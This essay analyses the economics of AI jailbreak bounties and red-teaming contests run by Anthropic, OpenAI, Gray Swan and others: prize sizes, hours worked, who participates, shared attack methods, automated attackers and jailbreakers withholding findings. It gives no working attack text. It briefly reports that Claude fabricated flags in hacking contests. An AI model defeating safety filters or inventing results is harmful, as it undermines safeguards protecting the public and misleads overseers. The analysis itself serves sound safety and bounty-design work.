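According to *Constitutional Classifiers*, 800 people applied. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored their written answers for effort, skill and ethics. Anthropic invited 405 people, six of whom it had recruited in other ways. Of these, 183 became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the filters blocked them at least three times.

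Anthropic estimated participants' working time from usage logs and calibrated the estimate with a survey of 69 of them. The central estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic usually quotes "over 3,000 hours", which reflects the lower bound of that interval. By the central estimate, active participants averaged about 26 hours each over two months.

The top reward was $15,000 for a report with answers to all ten forbidden questions, and reports with fewer answers earned less. Nobody got answers to all ten. Anthropic still paid out $95,000, nearly all of it for partial successes. The total works out to about $20 an hour, but it could be anywhere from $13 to $29 because the number of hours is uncertain.

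An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Participants had no financial reason to go beyond that, and few did. Nine reports answered more than six questions at the half-detail standard, but none answered more than five with full detail. Many of the best-scoring answers were long technical texts that matched the grader's checklist but had little practical use. Anthropic acknowledges that people with enough incentive might have found stronger attacks.

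### What chance of success would justify the work

Someone who works *h* hours at a cost of *c* an hour for a prize of *V* breaks even if their chance of winning is

$$p^*=\frac{h\,c}{V}$$

At the $50 an hour used in earlier examples, 26 hours of work on a $15,000 prize breaks even if the chance of winning is 8.6%. If all 183 participants had faced those odds, about 16 would have found a universal jailbreak.

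The partial payments averaged about $500 per person, which lowers the required chance of winning to about 5%, but a 5% chance would still have meant nine or ten winners. Participants must have valued their time at much less than $50 an hour, overestimated their chances, or wanted something besides the money.

The lack of a winner also puts a rough limit on how easy the task can have been. Suppose every hour of work had the same small chance of success. If that chance had been higher than about one in 1,600, then 4,720 hours would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. At one in 1,600, someone whose time was worth $50 an hour and who worked only for the top prize would have needed a prize of about $79,000. This figure estimates the threshold in the pass/fail model, which is the smallest prize that attracts anyone motivated only by money. It falls to $54,000 if the low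 estimate of hours is right, and it is less reliable if many participants tried the same ideas.

### The public challenge of February 2025

Anthropic's next test, the eight-question challenge of February 2025, was open to everyone and ran for a week against a newer version of the system. The headline figures of 339 participants and roughly 3,700 hours include only people who got past the first question. In a footnote, Anthropic reports that 13,960 users took part, having more than 800,000 chats and spending over 10,000 hours in total.

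Counting everyone who made at least one attempt, entry was therefore about 41 times the headline number. The 339 averaged about 11 hours of work each, and everyone else about half an hour.

Four teams got through all eight questions. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that one used a universal jailbreak, one used a borderline-universal jailbreak, and two used several separate jailbreaks. The teams received $55,000 in total, but Anthropic had promised only $30,000. It decided afterwards to reward two of the teams, so the extra $25,000 can't have motivated anyone.

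| | First program | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Length | about two months | one week |
| Who could enter | 405 invited people | anyone |
| Top reward | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Questions | ten | eight |
| Feedback | one retry for most of the program | automatic grading, as often as wanted |
| Participants | 183 active | 339 past the first question |
| Hours per participant | 26 | 11 |
| Paid per hour | $20 | $15 |
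| Chance needed to break even at $50 an hour | 8.6% | 2.7% |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 |

Of the 339 participants in the challenge, one person or team found a universal jailbreak. That success rate of 0.3% is about a ninth of the rate needed for the $20,000 prize to repay the effort. The $30,000 that Anthropic had promised comes to about $8 per hour worked by the 339 participants, or about $3 per hour if the time of all 13,960 users is counted. As in many laboratory contests, people put in more effort than the prize money could repay.

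But the odds improved as people progressed. Only six entrants got past the seventh question, and four of those finished. The promised money averaged $88 for each of the 339 entrants, less than two hours' work at $50 an hour, but $5,000 for each of the last six, or 100 hours' work. The levels let people find out how good their chances were before they committed much time, whereas in a bounty without such feedback they have to guess.

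### Did the cash bring more effort?

Anthropic added the cash prizes on February 5, two days into the challenge, so comparing the days before and after could in principle measure the effect of cash. However, Anthropic has published only totals for the whole week.

All four successes came on the sixth and seventh days. The prizes may have drawn in better attackers or kept people working. But the successes could have come late even without prizes, because participants had been learning about the system all week and Anthropic didn't change the filters. The launch was also on a Monday, so those two days fell on a weekend, when people have more free time.

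Even daily figures would be hard to interpret. Curiosity about a new demonstration fades quickly, which would hide an effect of the money. The prize announcement was also publicity, which could have attracted people regardless of the money. The most useful figure would be the number of people who stopped before February 5 and came back afterwards. They already knew about the challenge, so publicity alone would be a weaker explanation for their return.

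### Why the two events can't be compared

The public challenge had a larger top reward than the first program and produced a universal jailbreak, but it also differed in many other ways. The filters in the first program were so strict that they would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Anthropic's chatbot. The later version was much more permissive, and Anthropic says it raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. Participants in the challenge could also check their answers with the automatic grader as often as they liked, which Anthropic says made the task easier than a real attack.

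The difference in results may be due to chance. Participants found one universal jailbreak in about 8,400 hours of work across the two events. If an hour of work had been equally likely to succeed in either event, there would have been a 44% chance of that jailbreak coming from the public challenge.

The payment rules also gave people different incentives. The first program paid for each good report, so one participant's success barely reduced what others could earn, while the challenge promised money only to whoever finished first. Participants in the first program earned more per hour, perhaps because Anthropic had limited how many people could take part.

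### Larger rewards and stronger filters

Anthropic (2025) then offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of updated filters on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. People from the first program and newly invited applicants took part. The program ended on May 18, 2025, and its participants moved to a new one on Claude Opus 4 later that month.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* gives results for four rounds of testing, with top rewards between $25,000 and $35,000. The first two rounds involved the same pair of models, so they probably include the results of these programs. A "high-risk vulnerability" in the table is an attack that got answers to more than five of the eight questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

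| Defence | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| A cheap filter backed by a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final version, on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The final version withstood 1,736 hours of work. The testers came from Anthropic's bounty program on HackerOne, and Anthropic paid them according to how many questions they answered. *Constitutional Classifiers++* doesn't mention an hourly wage, and it doesn't give the number of testers, so the hours per tester can't be calculated.

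Testers also got free access to the protected model, and some may have joined mainly for that. Anthropic counted only attempts by users whose requests the filters refused more than 5% of the time, to exclude people who were using the program for something else. Free access is a reward that doesn't depend on finding anything, so it can raise participation without adding any red-teaming.

A $25,000 prize for a universal jailbreak works out to about $16 an hour, before any smaller awards, if the time of testers who found nothing is included. The testers made about 174,000 attempts for each universal jailbreak, which would take roughly 1,500 hours at the final round's pace of about 114 attempts an hour. The winners estimated that the four universal jailbreaks in the first round took them an average of 27 hours each, which comes to more than $900 an hour if each earned the full $25,000.

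For the final version, a $35,000 reward covers 700 hours of work at $50 an hour. If participants had been breaking even on the top reward alone, 1,736 hours would have produced about 2.5 universal jailbreaks on average, but there would still have been none about 8% of the time. The reward may therefore have been too small to pay for the work, but the evidence is much weaker than for the first program.

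### What changed along with the $35,000 reward

Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000 for the last two rounds. Participants found 15 high-risk vulnerabilities in the first two rounds and six in the last two, and the number found per attempt fell by about half. The higher reward alone may not explain this drop.

The filters had improved in the meantime, and Anthropic had changed much of the program. It replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants the old questions with their grading checklists, and let them use the model without spending credits. The new questions alone could have changed the results, since more than 30 reports in the first program answered the easiest question and only four answered the hardest.

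The differences between rounds are also partly noise. If the oldest and newest systems in the table were equally hard to break, testers would still find at most one vulnerability in the newest about 15% of the time.

Anthropic also paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for attacks that answered only some of the questions, and it added a 5% bonus for each answer with at least 75% of an unprotected model's detail. Previously, participants gained nothing by getting more than half of that detail, and the bonus fixed this. The shift in rewards toward universal jailbreaks may have made the program less attractive to most people, even though the advertised maximum had gone up.

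For example, suppose a participant has a 2% chance of finding a universal jailbreak and a 20% chance of finding a partial one. If a universal jailbreak earns $25,000 and a partial one earns $5,000, the participant's expected reward is $1,500. If the amounts are $35,000 and $2,000, it falls to $1,100. (The partial amounts are invented, because Anthropic hasn't published them.) For someone with a 10% chance of a universal jailbreak and the same 20% chance of a partial one, the change raises the expected reward from $3,500 to $3,900. A steeper scale therefore favours the strongest participants and may drive others away.

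Nobody in the bounty program found a universal jailbreak of the third system in the table, so the $35,000 went unclaimed. Experts outside the program did find one, using automated tools and substantial effort. In the pass/fail model, the bounty participants may have faced a threshold above $35,000 because they had weaker tools or less experience. With a larger reward, they might have invested in better tools, or the reward might still have gone unclaimed.

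Anthropic's program is now permanent. Anthropic reviews applications continuously and pays up to $35,000 for each novel universal jailbreak, so more than one person can win. A participant loses a reward to a rival only if the rival reports the same jailbreak first. Entry near the threshold could therefore rise even more steeply than in the single-prize model, although Anthropic decides how many people to admit.

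### OpenAI's bounties

OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 in July for the first universal jailbreak to get ten questions about biology and chemistry past the safeguards of ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that can carry out tasks. OpenAI kept the prizes and number of questions for GPT-5 that autumn, but also required that the jailbreak not set off moderation.

The GPT-5.5 bounty of April 2026 kept the $25,000 prize but halved the number of questions from ten to five. For example, a technique that works on each question 80% of the time, independently of the others, would clear ten questions 11% of the time and five questions 33% of the time. The change would roughly triple the expected winnings of someone who has that technique. GPT-5.5 may also have had stronger safeguards, which would lower the chance of winning.

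On July 9, 2026, OpenAI doubled the prize and made the program permanent. For a participant who plans to spend 26 hours at $50 an hour and ignores the chance that somebody else wins first, the doubling lowers the chance of success needed to justify entering from 5.2% to 2.6%. It should therefore matter most to people who put their chances between those figures. Someone who expects a 10% chance would have entered at the old prize, and a 1% chance is still too low to justify entering.

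One part of this change is fairly close to a natural experiment. OpenAI kept GPT-5.5 in the program until July 27 and also raised the reward for that model, from the $25,000 offered since April to $50,000 for the last 19 days. Existing participants didn't have to reapply, so OpenAI could compare how much time the same people spent on the same model before and after July 9.

That comparison would have two obvious biases. GPT-5.6 became a target for the same reward on the same day, which would have drawn people away from GPT-5.5. The approaching deadline would have encouraged some participants to hurry. These biases work in opposite directions, but there is no reason to think they cancel out.

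### Why outsiders can't test the doubling

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report released on the day of the increase, describes other efforts to find jailbreaks. Four private red-teaming organisations tested the safeguards for more than a month, and OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of computing time on automated searches. The sections on these tests don't give the number of bounty applicants or any bounty results.

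OpenAI also didn't say in July whether anyone had won the GPT-5.5 prize. The original terms promised money only for the first universal jailbreak, so OpenAI would have had little reason to raise the prize if somebody had already claimed it. This suggests that the prize was still unclaimed, unless OpenAI had decided to pay more than one winner.

Confidentiality rules make it hard for researchers to find participants and ask how many hours they worked or whether a larger reward changed their plans. OpenAI requires participants in its GPT-5.5 program to keep all prompts, findings and communications confidential. Anthropic allows participants in its permanent program to reveal that they take part, but little else, and they may not name one another.

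These agreements don't stop the companies from publishing totals. Anthropic has released the number of attempts, the hours spent and the results without revealing how the attacks worked. OpenAI could also publish weekly counts of applicants, admitted participants, people who made an attempt, and hours worked on each model. Without the number admitted each week, we can't tell whether a change in participation after July was due to the prize or to OpenAI admitting more people.

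Factors other than money also affect success. According to the system card, the UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity tasks in every round of its testing, often within hours. It had the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and could see the safety monitor's reasoning, which real attackers can't. Its task differed from the biology bounty, so the results aren't directly comparable. But a sponsor who wants more findings could give participants better information instead of a larger prize.

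Successful testing also makes the task harder for the next person. OpenAI reproduces the jailbreaks that people report and tries to block them. The best universal jailbreak from its automated search succeeded on 10% of cybersecurity tasks at first and on none after the fixes. The chance of success in a permanent program can therefore fall over time, and the company may have to keep raising the reward to keep people interested. Rewards would then rise alongside difficulty, as they did in Taskcn's ordinary records.

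### How invitations limit the effect of a prize

Even complete records might show little change in participation as prizes increase, because both companies choose who gets in. A larger prize can make more people want to enter, but participation can't exceed the number of places.

The table repeats the earlier pass/fail example, in which taking part costs $500, but with entry limited to 30 people. The figures are again invented.

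| Each entrant's chance of success | Entrants at $25,000 | Entrants at $50,000 | Chance of a find at $25,000 | Chance of a find at $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 30 | 96% | 96% |
| 5% | 30 | 30 | 79% | 79% |
| 3% | 29 | 30 | 59% | 60% |
| 2% | 1 | 30 | 2% | 45% |
| 1% | 0 | 1 | 0% | 1% |

When each entrant has a 3% chance of success, doubling the prize raises the number of entrants from 29 to 94 if entry is open, but only from 29 to 30 if there are 30 places. With that limit, doubling the prize has a large effect only when each entrant's chance is 2%, where $25,000 is exactly at the threshold. Even then, the limit cuts the chance that someone finds a jailbreak from 80% to 45%.

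Anthropic's first program invited 405 of its 800 applicants, and fewer than half of those invited became active. If a larger prize had doubled the number of applications and Anthropic had still invited 405 people, participation could have risen only if a larger share of them had become active. If all of them had, participation would have grown by a factor of 2.2.

The number of applications is also an imperfect measure of interest in the prize, because applying became easier at the same time as the prize doubled. In 2025, OpenAI asked applicants to the GPT-5 bounty for a 150-word plan and gave them three weeks to apply. By July 2026, it asked only for a name, affiliation and experience, and set no deadline.

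A larger prize can still improve a program with a fixed number of places, because participants may work longer. The standard models predict this when the number of entrants can't change. At Google, too, higher rewards changed what existing researchers found more than they changed the number of newcomers.

The company can also be more selective. If 1,600 people had applied for the 405 places, Anthropic could have taken the best quarter instead of the best half. If its scores for skill and effort predict success, and the extra applicants are as good as the earlier ones, the larger prize would raise each participant's chance of success without adding participants. Detecting that effect would require the application scores as well as the results, but Anthropic has published only the overall distribution of scores for the people it invited.

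## Who enters, how skilled they are and how independently they work

Sponsors pay for a crowd hoping for many different attempts from skilled people. Gray Swan's *Test Safety at Scale* advertises more than 23,000 people who "think differently than any internal team". In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a Gray Swan speaker describes models facing "essentially the whole world of red-teamers". But in the indirect prompt injection competition, 50 of the 464 entrants produced about 88% of the successful attacks, and red-teamers learn many of their methods from one another. In the search models described earlier, each person's chance of success is independent of everyone else's. If everyone tries the same few ideas, a sponsor may learn little more from a thousand failures than from a hundred.

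### A few people do most of the work

Dziemian and colleagues found that the top 50 participants made 88% of the attempts and had the same share of the successes. They averaged roughly 4,800 attempts and 150 successes each, compared with 79 attempts and 2.5 successes for each of the other 414.

The equal shares are a little surprising. If the same 50 people topped both lists, their attempts succeeded no more often than anyone else's, and they won by making more attempts. Dziemian and colleagues call these people skilled, which may still be right, because the two lists may not match, or better attackers may have spent more of their time on hard models. Success rates for each person on each model would show whether they were more skilled.

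Over the two weeks of the main waves, 4,800 attempts is about 340 a day. Most were probably small edits, or the same text tried in different scenarios.

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each person's share of the total, adding the squares and dividing one by the sum. The result is the number of equally active people who would produce the same concentration. If the top 50 all made the same number of attempts, that number is about 64. The true figure must be lower, because some of the 50 surely made more attempts than others.

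Breaks look less concentrated among the top participants in Gray Swan's spring 2025 agent challenge, but its scoring may explain that. The top ten on the final table, out of almost 2,000 participants, made 8,955 breaks, or 14% of the total. The top five made 924 each, apparently because they had no targets left. Even if 50 people had reached that limit, they would have made only about 74% of the breaks.

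Turnout is therefore a poor measure of a larger prize's effect. In the injection competition, one more entrant like the top 50 would have added as many attempts as 60 of the others. A prize increase that attracted 100 more casual entrants would have raised the number of attempts by about 3%, slightly less than one that attracted two more entrants like the top 50.

### Whether the same people keep winning

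Some names recur in the prize records. According to Learn Prompting, Valen Tagliabue won the first HackAPrompt and was a winner of Anthropic's public challenge. Kameron Bettridge, a security engineer at a games company who competes as Clovis Mint, came fourth in the agent challenge and earned more from it than anyone else in the top ten. He competed in more than 1,000 challenges on the platform in less than a year, according to *This AI Startup's Army Of 15,000 Hackers*.

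These are anecdotes, and nobody appears to have published a rate of repeat wins. Gray Swan could calculate one from its payment records. In the agent challenge, it paid 161 of almost 2,000 people. If two events had the same 2,000 entrants and each paid 161 of them at random, about 13 people would win money in both. A much larger overlap would be evidence that winning depends on lasting differences between people, which could be in free time as well as skill.

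The best competitors may also stop entering. Gray Swan says it has hired or contracted more than fourteen Arena winners, some of whom now design the challenges. Bettridge is one of those it hired. The company still benefits from their skill, but a later competition may have fewer strong entrants even if its turnout is higher.

Entrants also differ in the kind of skill they have. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) sorts earlier exercises by whether they used expert red-teamers, experts in other fields, or crowdworkers. The CSET participant who won a grand prize at DEF CON got a model to summarise laws that didn't exist, and he credited his success partly to knowing where wrong answers do harm. He concluded that companies need subject experts, such as lawyers, to judge a model's safety. Such experts may never see a prize advertised on a hacking platform.

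Beginners can still do well. Learn Prompting says many past HackAPrompt winners started with no red-teaming experience. But they were attacking 2023 models, and Gray Swan's chief executive told Kahn in 2026 that fewer people can now break the newer ones.

### Why people attack AI models

The most detailed evidence on motives comes from before most of the prize money was offered. In *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023 who had been making language models misbehave. They included professors, a penetration tester, a game designer and someone who worked in inventory at a cannabis farm. Most did it mainly for its own sake and in their own time. The motives they mentioned included curiosity, fun, concern about what AI might do, jobs and attention online.

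Inie and colleagues began with the people who posted most about jailbreaks and then asked them to suggest others, so the sample leans towards people who like an audience. Software bug hunters, by contrast, put money first in the survey described earlier. They already had a market for their findings, which jailbreakers at the time mostly lacked.

Curiosity and fun should weaken the response to prizes, because people who enjoy an activity will do some of it without pay. In 2023 more than 2,200 people took part in the red-teaming event at DEF CON, where the prizes were three graphics cards worth about $4,500 each, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages*. The prizes were worth about $6 per participant, though many participants were at the convention anyway. The winner said it was "just really fun".

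Fun probably stops motivating people well before they finish a hard task. Apart from the professionals, most of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack, while active participants in Anthropic's first bounty averaged about 26 hours. Curiosity may be enough to bring people in, with money mattering more for keeping them at work on a hard target, though nobody seems to have tested this.

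Entrants hoping for a job also respond less to cash, because a job can be worth far more than the prize. Places six to ten on the agent challenge's main leaderboard each paid $500, and everyone in the top ten also won a fast-tracked job interview. If, for illustration, the interview gave someone a 20% chance of a job worth $50,000 more to them than their present one, the place would be worth $10,500, and doubling the cash would raise that by only about 5%. These entrants should still compete hard for rank, so a sponsor could get more effort by offering more interviews.

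Reputation could weaken or strengthen entrants' response to a larger prize. If its value is fixed, it dilutes a prize increase just as a job does. But a record prize also attracts press coverage and may make winning more prestigious, which would strengthen the response. Bounties with strict confidentiality rules offer little public recognition, so they have to rely more on money to attract entrants.

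People who worry about AI may want publicity more than money. One interviewee in the study by Inie and colleagues wanted the public to see that AI systems "will break down immediately" against a clever opponent. A confidential $50,000 bounty wouldn't give him that publicity, so he might prefer to publish his jailbreak for free.

Community is the motive that conflicts most directly with prizes. Interviewees described group chats in which people built on one another's ideas and were careful to give credit. A prize for the first success penalises anyone who shares a method too early. A larger prize could therefore make people more secretive, so their attempts would be more independent but beginners would get less help.

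Some red-teamers mostly don't work for prizes. The researchers interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) took up red-teaming to fill technical gaps, to improve safety, because of their organisations, or after watching people do it online. More prize money probably wouldn't change their research plans.

The same person can have several of these motives, and the motives can change. Bettridge began because he found it funny to see a model fail. He later won $9,262 in one competition and got a job from it.

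### Reused attacks and shared methods

After the injection competition, Dziemian and colleagues searched the successful attacks for families that shared nearly the same wording and had worked in at least three scenarios, and found five.

| Family, by number of scenarios | Scenarios | Models | Attacks | People who used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 9 | 63 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 5 | 11 | 1 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 18 | 1 |
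| 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 9 | 19 | 9 |

One person's template succeeded 63 times across 21 of the 41 scenarios, so counting each success as a separate discovery would greatly overestimate how much the participants had found.

But a family with a single user is not evidence that entrants copied from one another, because if the template had spread during the competition, other people's copies should have appeared in the same family. Only the fifth family has more than one user, and Dziemian and colleagues suggest that people may have arrived at similar attacks because they already knew the same techniques. The search would have missed anyone who borrowed an idea and rewrote it.

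The five families contain only 117 attacks, so most of the 8,648 successes did not come from widely reused wording. Attempts overlapped much more in their general approach. Dziemian and colleagues sorted them into 27 strategies, with about four per attempt. The most common strategy appears in about half of all attempts, though some overlap is inevitable with categories this broad.

One person's attempts can also be closely related, because many of them can be variations on the same idea. Bettridge told Gray Swan that in one scenario his usual method worked on every model except Anthropic's newest. He spent several hours rewording it without success, then started again with a different approach and succeeded in about ten minutes.

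Red-teamers have many ways to learn the same methods. Gray Swan invites people to share tactics and team up on its Discord channel, which had nearly 7,000 members after the agent challenge. Wyatt Walls, who came second in that challenge, posted a public tutorial about a month after it closed. Professionals use these sources too. Members of one company's red team told Inie and colleagues that they started with an academic framework, then did what "literally every Twitter user" had been doing and built a new set of tools.

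Formal teams further reduce the number of separate efforts. Microsoft's email competition had 224 teams, so it had at most 224 separate efforts. Larger teams didn't always do better. Microsoft reports that the winning team had one member, who solved 36 of the 40 levels and beat a team of professionals from the security company Trend Micro.

### Attacks that carry over between models

The targets aren't independent either. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on other models, the 44 that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the others. Attacks that had broken other models rarely worked on Opus, and none of those that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, did.

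In the agent challenge, one template produced violations in 45% to 58% of the behaviours tested on three of Google's Gemini models, and in 33% on two models from other companies. Models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. Because one attack can work on several models, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* warns of "correlated failures" across AI systems.

A company with a strong model learns little from a crowd's attacks on weaker ones. Opus received only about 4% of the attempts in the injection competition. Most models were each tested by about a third of the 464 entrants, so the total overstates how many people tested any one of them. Any shared methods would further reduce the number of independent testers.

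### What a crowd's failure shows

An illustrative example with invented probabilities shows how much independence matters. Suppose that 464 people attack a model that somebody could break, and that each has an independent 1% chance of success. The chance that they all fail is

$$0.99^{464}\approx 0.9\%$$

Now suppose that they all rely on the same toolkit. Half the time the toolkit is useless against this model and nobody can succeed. The other half of the time it suits the model, and each person has a 2% chance. The average chance per person is still 1%, but the chance that everyone fails is now

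$$0.5+0.5\times 0.98^{464}\approx 50\%$$

Even with ten thousand entrants, the chance that everyone fails would still be 50%, because they would all depend on whether the same toolkit works. A crowd of any size that shares one toolkit is no more likely to produce a success than about 69 people working independently.

The next table divides the same 464 people into equal groups. Each group has its own toolkit, which works or fails independently of the others.

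| Separate toolkits | People sharing each one | Chance that everyone fails | Equivalent number of independent people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 464 | 50% | 69 |
| 2 | 232 | 25% | 136 |
| 4 | 116 | 9% | 239 |
| 8 | 58 | 3% | 337 |
| 464 | 1 | 0.9% | 464 |

Most of the improvement comes from the first few toolkits. A sponsor with one large community would gain far more from recruiting a second group with different habits than from doubling the size of the first.

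Correlation also changes what a company can conclude when nobody wins. Suppose that before the competition there was a 50% chance that the model was breakable in the way just described, and that otherwise nobody could break it. If 464 independent people fail, the probability that it is breakable falls to about 0.9%. If they shared one toolkit, it falls only to 33%, although the public announcement that the model had withstood 464 attackers would be the same.

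The first result also depends on the headcount being right. If only 145 people attacked the model, about as many as attacked most models in the injection competition, there would be a 23% chance that all of them would fail, even if they were fully independent.

A shared toolkit also makes entering less attractive. Suppose a $25,000 bounty goes to one successful entrant chosen at random. If the 464 entrants work independently, somebody almost always wins, and each can expect about $53. If they share a toolkit, nobody wins half the time, and each can expect only $27. When the toolkit does work, about nine people succeed and eight of them earn nothing. A larger prize that attracts more people with the same methods therefore produces fewer finds than the earlier formulas predict.

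### When sharing methods helps the sponsor

Sharing could still help a sponsor, because it spreads good methods to people who would never have found them. The example leaves out this benefit because it holds the average chance of success at 1%. If each person working alone had only a 0.1% chance, all 464 would fail 63% of the time, compared with 50% with the shared toolkit.

In this example, sharing helps if each person's chance of success alone is below about 0.15% and hurts if it is higher, so it is more likely to help on the hardest targets. Anthropic's first two events produced one universal jailbreak among 522 main participants, or about 0.2% per participant. That is close to the 0.15% threshold, but a rate based on one success is very uncertain, and those participants may already have been sharing methods.

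Sharing also helps a sponsor who already knows about a weakness and wants many examples of it, perhaps to train a model. It is much less useful to a sponsor who wants evidence that no weakness exists.

A sponsor could get some of both benefits by having people work separately first and letting them share methods in a second round. If first-round successes stayed secret until the round ended, nobody could copy them. Halac and colleagues recommended hiding successes for a different reason, to stop people from losing hope.

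### Cheap attempts and automated attackers

Counting entrants is less informative now that a person doesn't have to write each attack. Bettridge had Claude write part of one attack, which was more than 4,000 words long. The CSET participant said automated testing software was a huge boost to anyone who learned to use it. If many entrants get ideas from the same few AI models, their attacks may also become more alike, even if they never speak to one another.

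AI systems have already entered software security contests on their own. According to Fortune's *Anthropic red team pushes AI models into the danger zone* (2025), Claude beat many human competitors in hacking contests, although it sometimes made up the secret codes that entrants have to find. In *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues report that an agent they built ranked 22nd out of 8,129 teams after three hours, when they switched it off, and won $50,000 in another event for AI teams.

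Jones (2025), in *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals*, reports that AI agents can outperform most professional penetration testers on a live network, at a fraction of the cost. This comparison tested software security, and jailbreaking may need different skills. But a jailbreak competition with an automatic grader gives an agent the same kind of quick feedback as a hacking contest.

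Once attempts become cheap, the number of attempts measures effort no better than the number of entrants does. In the all-pay model, entrants together spend as much as the prize is worth, so a $10,000 prize draws 10,000 attempts at $1 each, or 500,000 at two cents each, for the same total spending. A fall in cost of that size is realistic, since Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say they cut the cost of processing a billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) from $5,940 to $119. A sponsor who compared the number of attempts in two different years could therefore credit the prize for an increase that came from cheaper computing.

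Money spent is a better measure. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates how much an attacker would have to pay for a reliable jailbreak. It reports no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. If finding a jailbreak costs at least that much, a smaller bounty won't attract anyone who works only for the money, even if they are certain to win.

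Some organisers have replaced human attackers entirely with automated ones. Amazon did so in the *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (2025), a tournament on safe AI coding assistants, partly because ordinary users talking to the teams' experimental bots might have seen unsafe answers.

OpenAI ran what is probably the largest published automated search for jailbreaks, testing GPT-5.6 with the equivalent of about 80 chips running for a year. The best universal jailbreak it found worked on only a tenth of cybersecurity tasks, while the UK's AI Security Institute often found universal jailbreaks in the same field within hours. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the institute had inside information and may have tested different versions of the safeguards. Still, they suggest that a sponsor shouldn't rely on a huge number of automated attempts to replace a few skilled people with good information.

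### Contracted experts

A sponsor that hires experts knows who is working and doesn't have to guess how many people a prize will attract. The four private organisations that tested GPT-5.6 for OpenAI had information about its safeguards that real attackers wouldn't have. Many of these testers had worked on earlier launches, so they understood OpenAI's rules and could build on their previous attacks.

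That experience makes them better attackers, but it also makes their work on each new model less independent of their work on the last. If all four organisations have the same blind spot, it can persist from one launch to the next. Before release, OpenAI fixed everything they reported, but the UK institute expected further testing to find more jailbreaks like the ones it had found. This suggests that a different team with different habits could still have contributed.

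*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), a model argument that a developer's protections are adequate, combines contractors with participants in a public bounty. It recommends a diverse red team so that testers explore enough different ways around the safeguards. Diversity is a better argument for a public competition than the size of the crowd, because a few outsiders with unusual methods could be worth the whole prize fund even if contractors find most of the weaknesses.

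Diversity is hard to verify from a list of names or countries, since people in different countries may be reading the same posts. A sponsor could instead sort successful attacks by method, as Dziemian and colleagues did, and count the methods that only one group of testers found.

### People who may not report what they find

Some people who find a jailbreak have reasons not to report it, contrary to the assumption made so far. A criminal may want to use it, and a competitor may want to save it for a later event with a bigger prize. A professional who expects to test the next model could also benefit from holding some jailbreaks back.

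There seems to be no direct evidence on how common it is to keep a jailbreak secret. Inie and colleagues found no malicious intent among their interviewees but acknowledged that people were unlikely to admit to anything illegal. Their sample also began with people who had posted their jailbreaks, so it would miss those who kept theirs secret.

A larger prize can bring a sponsor more successful jailbreaks even if nobody does more red-teaming. Suppose someone already has a universal jailbreak and could get $30,000 for it elsewhere. With a $25,000 bounty, they would have no financial reason to report it to the sponsor instead. With a $50,000 bounty, they would if they thought they had more than a 60% chance of being first.

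Rising prizes can also encourage people to wait. Someone who expects a $25,000 bounty to double gains on average by holding back a jailbreak if there is a better than even chance that it will still work and nobody else will have reported it by then. A sponsor can make waiting riskier by updating its safeguards often, or remove the reason to wait by promising early winners any later increase.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* recommends giving red-teamers an incentive to get as far past the safeguards as they can. A bounty with a single prize for the first universal jailbreak gives little incentive to report a second one, which may earn nothing. Anthropic's standing program pays for each new universal jailbreak, so anyone who finds a second one has a reason to report it.
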